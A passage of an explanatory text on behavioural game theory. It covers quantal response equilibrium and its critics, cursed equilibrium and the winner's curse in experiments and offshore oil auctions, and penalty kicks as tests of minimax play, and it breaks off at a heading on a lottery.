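Limited reasoning predicts behaviour better than Nash equilibrium here. Suppose a level-1 traveller thinks every claim from 180 to 300 is equally likely. If she raises her claim from x to x + 1, she earns one more cent against everyone who claims more than x. But she no longer collects R from an opponent at x + 1, because they now tie, and she must pay R to an opponent at x, with whom she used to tie. Raising her claim therefore increases her expected payoff only if 300 − x is larger than 2R. She claims about 290 when R is 5 and 180 when R is 180, close to what people did in both versions.

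The same reasoning doesn't predict Column's choice in matching pennies. If Row is equally likely to choose either option, Left and Right are worth the same to Column, yet 84% of Column players chose Right in the $3.20 game. They must have considered how Row would respond to the payoffs. Explaining their choices requires a model of mutual expectations in which the size of incentives matters.

### Quantal response equilibrium

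The usual way to make choices depend on the size of incentives is the logit rule. If option i has expected payoff πᵢ, the player chooses it with probability

Pᵢ = e^(λπᵢ) / (e^(λπ₁) + e^(λπ₂) + … + e^(λπₘ))

where m is the number of options and λ is precision. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are e raised to λ times the difference in payoff. At λ = 1, an advantage of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, or 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 20 to 1, or 95%. At λ = 0 the player ignores payoffs, and as λ grows the rule approaches an exact best response.

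This rule describes one player who faces known probabilities. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended it to games, where each player's expected payoffs depend on how the others choose, and the others' choices depend on their own expected payoffs. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point, meaning a set of choice probabilities that stays the same when every player computes expected payoffs from it and applies the noisy rule.

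Take a game like the asymmetric matching pennies but with simpler numbers. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Row expects 4q from Top and 1 − q from Bottom, which are equal at q = 0.20. Column expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, which are equal at p = 0.50. So in the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half of the time and Column plays Left a fifth of the time.

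With logit choice the two conditions become

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(5q − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(1 − 2p)))

These equations have no algebraic solution, but repeated substitution solves them. If λ = 1 and Column starts by choosing evenly, Top is worth 2 to Row and Bottom 0.5, so Row chooses Top 82% of the time. Left is then worth 0.18 to Column and Right 0.82, so Column chooses Left 35% of the time. That makes Top less attractive, and Row chooses it 68% of the time. Column then chooses Left 41% of the time, Row chooses Top 74% of the time, and the swings narrow until the shares settle at 72% Top and 39% Left. At those shares Top is worth 1.56 and Bottom 0.61, and this gap of 0.95 gives 72% again.

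The Nash probabilities, 50% Top and 20% Left, do not reproduce themselves in this way. They make both players indifferent, and an indifferent logit player chooses each option half of the time, so Column would choose Left 50% of the time. Column chooses Left about 20% of the time only if Row chooses Top more than half of the time, which makes Left worse than Right for Column.

| λ | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
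| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 46% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 2 | 72% | 29% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| Nash | 50% | 20% |

Row therefore chooses Top more often than equilibrium predicts unless choice is wholly random or wholly exact. The probability of Top does not exceed about 73% at any precision λ.

### Mistakes or private motives

The logit rule can also be derived by assuming that each option's expected payoff is shifted by a random disturbance and that the player picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the logit formula follows exactly. A higher λ means smaller disturbances.

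The disturbances can be read as mistakes. The player misjudges what each option is worth, perhaps because working it out takes effort, and a small misjudgement reverses the choice only when the options are close. The disturbances can also be read as real motives that the player knows about and the analyst does not, such as a liking for one option or a drawback that the payoff table leaves out. If each player's disturbances are private and independent of the others', and everybody knows their distribution, the same QRE formula also describes an ordinary equilibrium among fully rational players with private information.

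Choice frequencies from a single game are not enough to tell whether noisy choices reflect mistakes or private motives, but the difference matters in practice. Better advice or a calculator should reduce mistakes and benefit the players, but neither would change a private motive. The private-motive reading suits fields where the analyst can only guess at the payoffs, and political scientists have applied the model to elections and international crises.

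Neither reading explains how players come to hold correct beliefs about each other's noise, which Crawford and colleagues regard as QRE's weakest point. Players may not need such beliefs in repeated play. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, point out that a player can estimate each option's expected payoff from its average past payoff, without knowing the payoff table. People who do this and favour the better options can settle at a QRE.

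That cannot happen in a game people play once, so for those games Goeree and Holt propose noisy introspection. A player thinks about what the opponent will do, what the opponent expects her to do, and so on. Each further step is noisier, so distant steps approach random guessing. In 37 simple matrix games, they estimated that the noise grows about fourfold with each step. If the noise were the same at every step and the reasoning converged, it would converge to a logit QRE.

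### Can QRE fit anything?

By the early 2000s, QRE had fitted data from auctions, bargaining, coordination games and the traveller's dilemma, and Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote that it "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash". Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, examined how well these fits supported the theory. They proved that, without strong assumptions about the disturbances, QRE can match any pattern of behaviour in any single game, provided every option has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the disturbances average zero and are independent across options, or if they are correlated but follow the same distribution for every option.

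In the worked game, suppose Column goes Left 39% of the time, which makes Top worth 0.95 more than Bottom, but Row still chooses Bottom 90% of the time. Suppose also that the disturbance on Top is always zero, while the disturbance on Bottom is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, so that it averages zero. Whenever it is +1, Bottom comes out ahead by 0.05, so Row chooses Bottom exactly 90% of the time. A similar disturbance can match whatever Column does, so QRE fits this behaviour perfectly even though Row nearly always takes the worse option.

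Haile and colleagues stress that this is an objection to a way of testing QRE, not to the idea itself. Applied work nearly always assumes the logit form, which excludes many outcomes, though how many depends on the game. In one game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, each player has three options, and logit QRE predicts that each almost never uses one of them, as most theories would. It can produce essentially any split between the other two, as long as players choose the equilibrium option at least as often as the other, so a good fit in that game is little evidence for the theory.

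Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) replied in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* by restricting how players respond to payoffs instead of specifying the disturbances. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. An option must become more likely when its expected payoff rises and the others stay fixed, and it must be more likely than any option with a lower expected payoff. The perverse Row player violates the last condition.

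These conditions rule out most outcomes even without the logit formula. In the worked game, if Row chose Top less than half the time, Column would favour Left. That would make Top the better option, so Row would choose it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Top must therefore be above 50%. Column then favours Right, so Left is below 50%, and Left must be above 20% or Row would prefer Bottom. Only 15% of the possible combinations of p and q meet these conditions.

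Goeree and Holt's matching pennies results pass the same kind of test in both altered games. With $3.20 at stake, the test requires the share choosing Top to be above 50% and the share choosing Left to be between 12.5% and 50%. The observed shares were 96% and 16%. With 44 cents at stake, Top must be below 50% and Left between 50% and 91%, and the observed shares were 8% and 80%.

### One precision for many games

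A stricter test changes the game while holding the distribution of the disturbances fixed. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a version that does not require the logit formula. If only the payoffs change, choices must on balance move towards the options whose expected payoffs have risen. When each player has two options, people should choose an option more often as its advantage in expected payoff grows.

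In the three matching pennies games, players in both roles chose an option more often when its actual payoff advantage was larger. Top's advantage over Bottom was −4.8 cents in the 44-cent game, −1.6 in the symmetric game and +11.2 in the $3.20 game, and Row players chose Top 8%, 48% and 96% of the time. Left's advantage over Right was −36.8 cents in the $3.20 game, +1.6 in the symmetric game and +33.6 in the 44-cent game, and Column players chose Left 16%, 48% and 80% of the time.

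But the two roles responded very differently to money. With payoffs in cents, the Column players' choices in the $3.20 game imply a λ of about 0.045, and the Row players' choices imply about 0.28, roughly six times as much. In the 44-cent game the ratio is about twelve. If both roles must share one λ, logit QRE never predicts Top more than about 85% of the time in the $3.20 game. These estimates are rough, with 25 people in each role, but other studies have found the same problem. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found in 2000 that a single λ for both players did not fit their matching pennies games, and they proposed separate ones. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected the standard form in 2003 and found that it fitted once they assumed that players dislike risk.

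Using one value of λ across different games is harder still. Haile and colleagues note that most studies estimate a new value for each treatment. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed value predicted poorly and that the best value depended on the scale of the payoffs. This is partly because doubling every payoff has the same effect in the logit formula as doubling λ. Other studies found that the best-fitting value changed as players gained experience. In the traveller's dilemma, however, Capra and co-authors explained the response to different penalties with one value.

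Selten and Chmura ran the largest comparison of this kind, using twelve games in which each player had two options and the only equilibrium was mixed. In each of 108 groups, four Row players and four Column players met at random over 200 rounds. The study compared QRE, with one λ for all twelve games, with Nash equilibrium and three concepts based on learning. In action-sampling equilibrium, a player best-responds to a remembered sample of seven of the opponents' past choices. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player tries each option several times and picks the one that earned more. In impulse balance equilibrium, players shift towards whatever would have earned more in the last round, and losses count double.

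Selten and Chmura ranked QRE fourth, ahead of Nash only. But Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) found errors in the calculations and published a comment. After correction, Nash clearly fitted worst and the other four did about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but replied that the two sampling concepts still fitted better than QRE by statistically significant margins, and that no comparison favoured QRE. They also pointed out that the comment's estimates of λ ranged from 0 to 3.62 across sets of very simple games. They argued that an analyst who has to choose λ after seeing the data has not made a prediction, and this remains the strongest reason to prefer a concept with no parameter to adjust.

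### Mixed precision and mistaken beliefs

A single λ may fail partly because people differ. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer let λ vary across players and compare two assumptions about beliefs. In heterogeneous QRE, everyone knows the true distribution of λ. In truncated QRE, players consider only opponents with a lower λ than their own, so they underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs. The cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of truncated QRE, so one family of models covers both noisy choice and limited reasoning.

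The difference in beliefs changes the prediction in the worked game. Suppose half of the players choose at random and the other half, the sharp players, always choose the option they think is better. If the sharp players know this, sharp Row players choose Top and sharp Column players foresee it and choose Right. Overall play is then 75% Top and 25% Left. If the sharp players instead think everybody else is random, sharp Row players still choose Top, but sharp Column players see no difference between Left and Right and split evenly, so Left rises to 50%. In Goeree and Holt's $3.20 game, Column players chose Right 84% of the time. This fits the first case much better than the second, or else a truncated model with at least one more layer of players who anticipate the sharp ones.

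M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2018, does not assume exact beliefs or a formula for noise. It requires only that players choose options more often when they believe those options pay more, and that their beliefs, though possibly wrong, rank the options in the order of their true payoffs. It therefore predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of a single point. In the worked game, it allows the same choices as regular QRE, with Top above 50% and Left between 20% and 50%. Row can hold any belief that puts Left above 20%, and Column can hold any belief that puts Top above 50%. M equilibrium has no parameter to adjust, so it is easy to refute, since data outside the region contradict it. However, it gives no basis for predicting 55% Top rather than 95%.

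### Correlated choices

All of these versions keep Nash's assumption that players randomise independently. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) drop it in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They start from Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of choices at random and privately recommends to each player their part in it. The distribution the mediator draws from is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Correlated QRE allows each player a limited gain, called slack, from disobeying each recommendation. Many distributions usually meet these limits, and the model selects the one closest to uniform. With no slack this is a correlated equilibrium, and with enough slack it is uniformly random choice.

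They fitted the model to Selten and Chmura's twelve games and scored it by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted frequencies are from observed ones and is zero for a perfect match.

| Model | Adjustable numbers per game | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.0847 |
| Logit QRE | 1 | 0.0093 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack | 1 | 0.0072 |
| Correlated QRE, one slack per player | 2 | 0.0057 |
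| Correlated QRE, one slack per option | 4 | 0.0040 |

The full model cuts the error of logit QRE by 57%, but it uses four adjustable numbers to fit four cell frequencies, only three of which are free because they sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues measured fit on the same data they used to estimate the slacks, so the gain may not carry over to new games. When each model has one adjustable number, correlated QRE does better in six games and logit QRE in five, with one tie.

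Plain logit QRE fits games 3, 4 and 5 better than even the full model does. In game 3 its divergence is 0.0002 against 0.0261, a gap too large to be due to chance. The source of any correlation is also unclear, since the players were matched at random and had no mediator or shared signal. Zhao and colleagues averaged the frequencies of groups that may have settled into different habits, which can create correlation even if the players in every pair chose independently.

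Zhao and colleagues also collected 201,600 single decisions in the same games from six OpenAI language models. When the language models played each other, the full correlated model had a 3% lower average divergence than logit QRE. Logit QRE did better by 11% when they combined human and AI choices, but no person had played a language model in those cases. They had multiplied the two sets of frequencies together, which makes the choices independent by construction.

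## Auctions and the winner's curse

In matching pennies and the traveller's dilemma, every player knows what each outcome pays. Companies bidding for offshore oil leases do not know what a lease is worth, because nobody can tell how much oil lies under the seabed until somebody drills. Each company estimates the amount from seismic surveys. Even if the estimates are right on average, some will be too high, and the company with the highest estimate will usually bid the most. Companies therefore tend to win the leases they have overvalued, and can lose money even if their geologists are unbiased.

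Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell described the winner's curse in 1971 while working for the oil company Arco. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their task was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco had won everything it bid for and strained its budget for a couple of years. They claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases. The survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* notes that economists have often argued over whether the curse exists, because it should not happen in equilibrium. A bidder who understands that winning suggests their estimate was too high will lower their bid enough to make winning profitable on average.

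### The takeover problem

In 1985, William Samuelson and Max Bazerman reduced the problem to one buyer and one seller. A company is worth v to its owner, who knows v. The buyer knows only that v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the company would be worth 1.5v to her. She makes a single offer, b, and the owner accepts if v is no higher than b.

An offer of 60 loses money on average, even though the average company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the buyer. Owners accept 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. Those companies are worth on average 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, so she loses an average of 15. At any price b, the companies she can buy are worth on average b/2 to their owners and 0.75b to her, so she loses an average of 0.25b whenever an owner accepts. Her best offer is therefore 0, even though every company would be worth more to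 her than to its owner.

Few people see this. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) reports that most of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects offered between 50 and 75. When later experimenters let people play 20 times and told them the result after each round, the average offer fell only from 57 to 55. People may learn so little because bad offers sometimes make a profit, which makes the results confusing. A buyer who offers 60 profits on a third of the deals she completes, those where v is between 40 and 60.

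### Cursed equilibrium

Bayesian Nash equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium to games with private information. In it, players correctly predict both how often the others will take each action and what each action implies about the others' private information. Eyster and Rabin keep the first assumption and weaken the second. In their cursed equilibrium, a player puts probability χ (chi) on the others acting in the same average way whatever they know, and probability 1 − χ on their true strategies. At χ = 0 this is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. At χ = 1, the fully cursed case, players infer nothing about the others' information from their actions.

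In the takeover problem, a fully cursed buyer correctly expects the owner to accept an offer of b with probability b/100, but she thinks that the company will be worth 75 to her if he does. A rational buyer knows that it will be worth 0.75b. For a buyer in between, the expected profit seems to be

(b/100) × [χ(75 − b) + (1 − χ)(0.75b − b)]

and the offer that maximises it is

b = 75χ / (0.5 + 1.5χ)

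The offer is 0 at χ = 0, 30 at χ = 0.5 and 37.5 at χ = 1. Even slight neglect raises it, to 11.5 at χ = 0.1. But no value of χ up to 1 produces the offers of 50 to 75 that most people made.

The theory does better on its prediction that neglect can make buyers offer too little. A higher offer raises both the chance of a deal and the quality of the companies on sale, and a cursed buyer underrates the second effect. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman tested this in 1994 by changing the range of possible values while keeping the company worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller.

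| Owner's value lies between | Best offer | Fully cursed offer | Average offer observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| 1.5 and 6 | 3 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Optimism or a love of winning would raise offers in all three games, so neither can explain the last row. Overconfidence can't explain it either, because the buyer has no private information to be overconfident about. But in both games where neglect matters, people's offers were slightly further from the best offer than full neglect predicts, so neglect can't be the only cause.

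The winner's curse may come from a general difficulty with hypothetical reasoning. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) describes an experiment that turned the takeover problem into a choice for one person. There was no owner to misjudge, but low offers still attracted only poor companies, and people overpaid as before. Cursed equilibrium explains the mistake by what players believe about each other, whereas these people seem to have had trouble working out what would be true if their offer succeeded. That trouble would produce the same mistake in a game.

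### Auctions in the laboratory

Auctioning a jar of coins is a simple way to demonstrate the winner's curse. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars that each held $8.00 to students, who could see the coins but not count them. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Thaler (1988) recommended the exercise to teachers, who could expect to make a profit from it.

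Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, controlled the information more tightly. The prize was worth the same to everyone, and each bidder received a private estimate of its value that could be wrong by up to a fixed amount in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. The highest bidder won and paid their own bid. Groups of three or four made money and seemed close to equilibrium, while groups of six or seven bid more aggressively and lost money.

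Suppose estimates can be wrong by up to $30. In equilibrium, bidders subtract about $30 from their estimates however many rivals they have. More rivals give them a reason to bid higher, to avoid losing, and a reason to bid lower, because the highest of many estimates is further from the true value. In this design the two effects cancel out. Fully cursed bidders respond only to the competition, so they subtract $60 divided by the number of bidders, which is $20 in a group of three but less than $9 in a group of seven. The predictions below follow from Eyster and Rabin's bidding formula and assume that the highest estimate wins.

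| Bidders | Average error in the highest estimate | Winner's profit in equilibrium | Winner's profit if fully cursed | Average profit observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $5.00 | $5.07 |
| 4 | $18.00 | $12.00 | −$3.00 | $8.75 |
| 6 | $21.40 | $8.60 | −$11.40 | $0.71 |
| 7 | $22.50 | $7.50 | −$13.90 | $2.06 |

Bidders in the small groups were therefore making the mistake too, but it was not large enough to cost them money. Eyster and Rabin's estimates of χ from the bids average between 0.41 and 0.64 for groups of four to seven, with no upward trend. A constant degree of neglect is enough to explain why losses appear in large groups. The groups of three don't fit, since their estimated χ is 1.63 and the theory allows at most 1. People also overbid in first-price auctions with no common value to misjudge, and these estimates count that kind of overbidding as neglect.

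A cleaner test comes from a 1997 experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel. Two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum of the two. The higher bidder won and paid the lower bid. In equilibrium, each bids twice their own number. A fully cursed bidder adds 2.5, the average of the other's possible numbers, to their own number, whatever the other bids. This means bidding too much with a low number and too little with a high one. Inexperienced players' bids followed the line 2.95 + 1.00x, where x is the player's own number, close to the cursed prediction of 2.5 + x. After 25 auctions, the line was 2.02 + 1.31x. Its slope had moved about a third of the way to the equilibrium slope of 2, and the estimate of χ had fallen from 1.48 to 0.63. Some players may have preferred bids near the middle of the range, which would flatten the line in the same way. That preference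 can't explain the overbidding in Kagel and Levin's auctions, where bidders bid too high at every estimate.

Average profits can also improve because the worst bidders go bankrupt and leave. In a later set of auctions, reported in *First-Price Common Value Auctions* (Kagel et al., 1989), bidders consistently lost money early on. The survivors later made money, but far less than equilibrium predicts.

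### Construction executives

Students may be the wrong people to test. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, recruited executives from Houston construction firms who averaged more than 20 years in the industry. They used a type of auction contractors know, in which the lowest bidder wins a job and must carry it out at a cost nobody yet knows. The curse therefore falls on whoever most underestimates the cost. The true cost lay between $50 and $250, and each bidder received an estimate that could be wrong by up to $6, $12 or $24.

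With four bidders, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction, whereas equilibrium predicted a profit of $5.42. Three groups of economics students lost an average of $0.37, whereas equilibrium predicted a profit of $5.02. In both populations, about two-thirds of winning bids were so low that the bidder should have expected a loss. The executives' losses grew with seven bidders. In some auctions, Dyer and colleagues also announced the highest of the private estimates. Equilibrium predicted that this would lower the winning bid by about $1.60, because better information makes bidders less cautious, but the winning bid rose by $2.91. The executives seem to have realised from the announcement that they had been bidding too low.

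The evidence comes from one group of executives and 24 four-bidder auctions. An average loss of $1 could be due to chance, but a shortfall of more than $6 from the prediction is much less likely to be. The executives asked relevant questions and responded to their estimates, so Dyer and colleagues concluded that the executives had taken the task seriously.

Such executives stay in business partly because some of the difference between real construction bids reflects each firm's own circumstances, such as how busy it is, rather than its guess about the cost. After the experiment's instructions, one executive asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" Contractors can also recover some losses by renegotiating. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, a later study of the industry, describes mechanisms that let firms escape the curse even after bidding too low. But every contractor Dyer and colleagues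 interviewed knew of projects that had lost large sums. The researchers concluded that executives avoid the curse at work through rules of thumb learned in their own trade, and that these rules do not carry over to an unfamiliar auction.

### Noise, neglect or limited reasoning

Overbidding can have causes other than neglect. Level-k reasoning can lead to the same mistake, and Crawford and Iriberri (2007) proposed it in *Level-k Auctions* as a rival explanation of the winner's curse. Noisy choice can also raise bids if bidding too high costs less than bidding too low.

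*Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions* (Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) compares three explanations of overbidding in a game where two bidders each see a whole number from 0 to 10 and the prize is worth the higher number. The winner pays the loser's bid. In equilibrium, both bid their own number. But if your rival does that, you lose nothing by overbidding, because you pay the rival's number and the prize is worth at least that much. Even a little noise in bidding will therefore produce many high bids, and once some people overbid, others can lose money by winning.

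An earlier experiment with this game, by Asen Ivanov, Dan Levin and Muriel Niederle, seemed to refute explanations based on mistaken beliefs. After a first phase of ordinary bidding, each subject bid against a computer that copied the subject's own first-phase bids. The subjects could no longer be wrong about their opponent's strategy, yet many still overbid. More than a quarter of the subjects bid $100 or more at least once for a prize worth at most $10, and some bid $1 million.

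Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 46 Caltech students and got much less extreme bids. They then fitted QRE alone and combined with cursed or level-k beliefs. On their scale, random bidding scores 0 and a model that reproduces the observed frequencies exactly scores 1.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| QRE, same precision for everyone | 0.40 |
| QRE, precision varies by person | 0.54 |
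| The same, with cursed beliefs | 0.58 |
| The same, with level-k beliefs | 0.59 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting some people be noisier than others. Allowing for mistaken beliefs adds a little, but the data are not enough to distinguish the two kinds of mistaken belief. The difference between the last two models is not statistically significant, and no model was clearly the best fit for 31 of the 46 students. The estimated χ in the second-to-last model is only 0.2, compared with 0.5 when the same model is fitted to the older experiment. The noise in the model evidently accounts for much of what would look like neglect in a model without noise.

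Camerer and colleagues then used each person's precision from the first phase to forecast their new bids against the computer in the second phase. For 36 of the 46 students, these forecasts did far better than a model of near-perfect best response. Persistent overbidding therefore doesn't rule out mistaken beliefs as an explanation, provided that the model also allows noisy choice. But noise can explain overbidding unusually easily in this game, because overbidding often costs nothing. In the takeover problem, by contrast, people still offer 60 even though it loses 9 on average, including refusals.

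### Oil companies in the field

The oil industry, where the idea of the winner's curse originated, also provides the best field data, because researchers can compare each bid with the oil and gas later produced. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied 1,200 leases off Louisiana and Texas that the US government sold between 1954 and 1969. After subtracting royalties, drilling costs and the winning bid, they put the average profit at $1.63 million per lease in 1972 dollars. This figure excludes companies' spending on surveys before the sale and values output at the prices of the time, which were much lower than those after 1973.

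If every company had won every lease it bid for, at the price it offered, the average profit would have been $3.76 million. Popular leases count several times in that average, but companies did worse on the leases they won than on all the leases they bid for, as Capen, Clapp and Campbell would have expected. Most companies still bid low enough to make money.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau calculated what each oil company would have earned by scaling all its bids for leases up or down while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Most would have gained by bidding less. Standard Oil of California would have raised its profit from $196 million to $358 million by cutting every bid by 70%. Texaco, which consistently overestimated what leases were worth, lost $374 million. These calculations use hindsight, and one or two big discoveries can change the result for a single company, but luck alone should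 have made about as many companies bid too little as too much.

Wildcat leases, in areas where nobody had drilled, lost money on average when they drew seven or more bidders, just as large laboratory groups did. Equilibrium can also explain this, because a company doesn't know how many rivals have surveyed a particular lease and must allow for a typical number when it bids. Its allowance will be too small on leases with many rivals and too large on those with few, and the two errors may cancel out.

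To distinguish between the explanations, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, counted potential bidders, meaning companies active in the surrounding area, instead of actual bidders. The data were consistent with equilibrium where there were more than six potential bidders, but where there were fewer, companies overbid because they had overestimated what the leases were worth. The data were also inconsistent with a model in which companies ignore what winning implies about a lease's value. Ignoring this information should do the most harm where there are many rivals, so the winner's curse does not easily explain the pattern.

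Leases next to known deposits offer another test, because companies that already held neighbouring leases knew more than outsiders. Theory predicts that outsiders will bid cautiously and roughly break even, and Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that outsiders' profits averaged zero while the neighbours earned high returns. Eyster and Rabin argue that outsiders had some information of their own from surveys they paid for and should have made a profit, so breaking even suggests a little neglect. They want researchers to estimate χ, the degree of neglect, from such data, since rejecting full neglect does not show that χ is zero. Their objection is fair, but the field evidence still suggests much less neglect than laboratory experiments do.

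Oil companies had advantages that laboratory subjects lack, including specialist staff and many sales to learn from. Arco made allowing for the curse a routine part of bidding, and Capen told AAPG Explorer that the company's simulations predicted reasonably well how many leases it would win and how much it would spend. Companies may also avoid the curse by not bidding. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, argue that fear of it can stop companies from bidding even when a sale would benefit both sides.

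### When players move in turn

Bidders in a sealed-bid auction have to imagine what their rivals' bids would reveal, while bidders in an English auction, where the price rises in the open, can watch rivals drop out. Cursed equilibrium predicts that English auctions raise more money than sealed first-price auctions, but a 1996 experiment by Levin, Kagel and Jean-François Richard found that they raised less. Eyster and Rabin suggest that people draw the right inference more easily from an action they can see than from one they have to imagine, and their model's single parameter, χ, cannot capture that difference.

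Cursed equilibrium treats a player's plan for the whole game as one action, so its prediction can depend on how the analyst writes the game down. Cursed sequential equilibrium, a later extension, applies the neglect separately after each move. A player who sees a move forms a weighted average of her old belief, with weight χ, and the correct update of that belief, with weight 1 − χ. Suppose that half of all used cars are good, that owners of good cars always refuse a first low offer, and that owners of bad cars refuse it half of the time. After a refusal, the chance that the car is good is 67%, but a buyer with χ = 0.5 learns too slowly and puts it at 58%. If owners respond to a second offer in the same way and this owner refuses again, the correct figure is 80% and hers is 66%.

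*The Winner's Curse in a Takeover Game with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Tan, 2025) applies this version to a takeover in which buyer and seller both have private information. In the model, the stakes and the inequality of their information affect how much the two learn from each other and how efficiently the company changes hands. Tan also tests experimentally whether playing different roles affects the neglect. People are also slow to draw inferences outside auctions, for instance when an audience doesn't ask why a studio has kept a film from critics.

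## Where equilibrium predicts well: football penalties and a Swedish lottery

Oil companies came closer to equilibrium than students did. Professional footballers taking and facing penalties also came close, as did the Swedish public, which made tens of thousands of bets a day on a new kind of lottery in 2007.

### Penalty kicks

In a penalty kick, one player shoots from 11 metres with only the goalkeeper to beat, and whatever one of them gains, the other loses. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal line, less time than a keeper needs to react and move, so the keeper has to pick a side at the same moment as the kicker.

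Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from television programmes between 1995 and 2000, mostly from the Spanish, Italian and English leagues. Kickers scored 80% of them. Right-footed players took 1,011 of the kicks and scored at these rates:

| | Keeper dives to his left | Keeper dives to his right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to the keeper's left** | 50% | 94% |
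| **Kick to the keeper's right** | 98% | 73% |

Right-footed players shoot better to the keeper's right. If keepers dived each way equally often, kicks to their right would score 85% of the time and kicks to their left 72%, so everybody would shoot right. In equilibrium, keepers dive right 70% of the time, and both kinds of kick then score 81%. The same calculation for the keeper implies that kickers shoot right 64% of the time. (These figures leave out shots down the middle, about 7% of the total.)

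Equilibrium therefore predicts that each kicker scores equally often on both sides. It also predicts that nobody can guess a player's next choice from earlier ones, because an opponent would exploit any pattern. But people who try to produce random sequences in experiments usually switch too often. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that professional tennis players also switched their serves too often, although they won equally often serving to either side.

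Palacios-Huerta tested individual players and found, as equilibrium predicts, that their success rates did not differ significantly between sides and that their choices did not depend on their own earlier choices, their opponents' choices or past results. According to Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021), he later found the same in Diego Maradona's career penalties. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) had a smaller sample, 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues, and could not test individuals because most players appeared five times or fewer. They worked out which predictions should still hold when the data mix different players, and the data supported those predictions.

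A test on one player is weak, though. If he takes 40 penalties, half to each side, and scores 80% overall, the gap between his scoring rates on the two sides has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so only a gap of about 25 points or more could be distinguished from chance. Palacios-Huerta nonetheless reports that his tests have substantial power to detect play that departs from equilibrium.

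The pooled figures fit less well. Right-footed players scored 83% of their kicks to the keeper's right and 76% to his left, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Kickers shot right 58% of the time and keepers dived right 60% of the time, so both favoured the right, but by less than equilibrium predicts. These figures don't refute the theory, because a gap in scoring rates can appear even if every player balances perfectly, for instance if better kickers shoot right more often. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a study of pairs of players who faced each other repeatedly, found that most players behaved as the theory predicts, but that treating different opponents as identical led to false rejections of the theory.

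### Does the skill carry into the laboratory?

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had professional footballers and college students play an abstract game with the structure of a penalty kick. The professionals played very close to equilibrium and the students did not. The same difference appeared in a game that was new to both groups and gave each player four options, which suggested that the professionals had learned a general skill.

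Wooders reanalysed the data in 2010 and disagreed. Professionals who had overused an option in the first half of the experiment tended to underuse it in the second, as if they were correcting their totals. People who choose at random don't do this, and by this measure the students were closer to equilibrium. In the same year, another team tested bridge professionals, world-class poker players, American professional footballers and students in similar games, and none of the four groups came close to equilibrium. On balance, the evidence suggests that players' skill at randomising mostly does not carry over from the pitch to experiments, much as the construction executives' caution did not carry over from their business.

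### The lowest number nobody else picks

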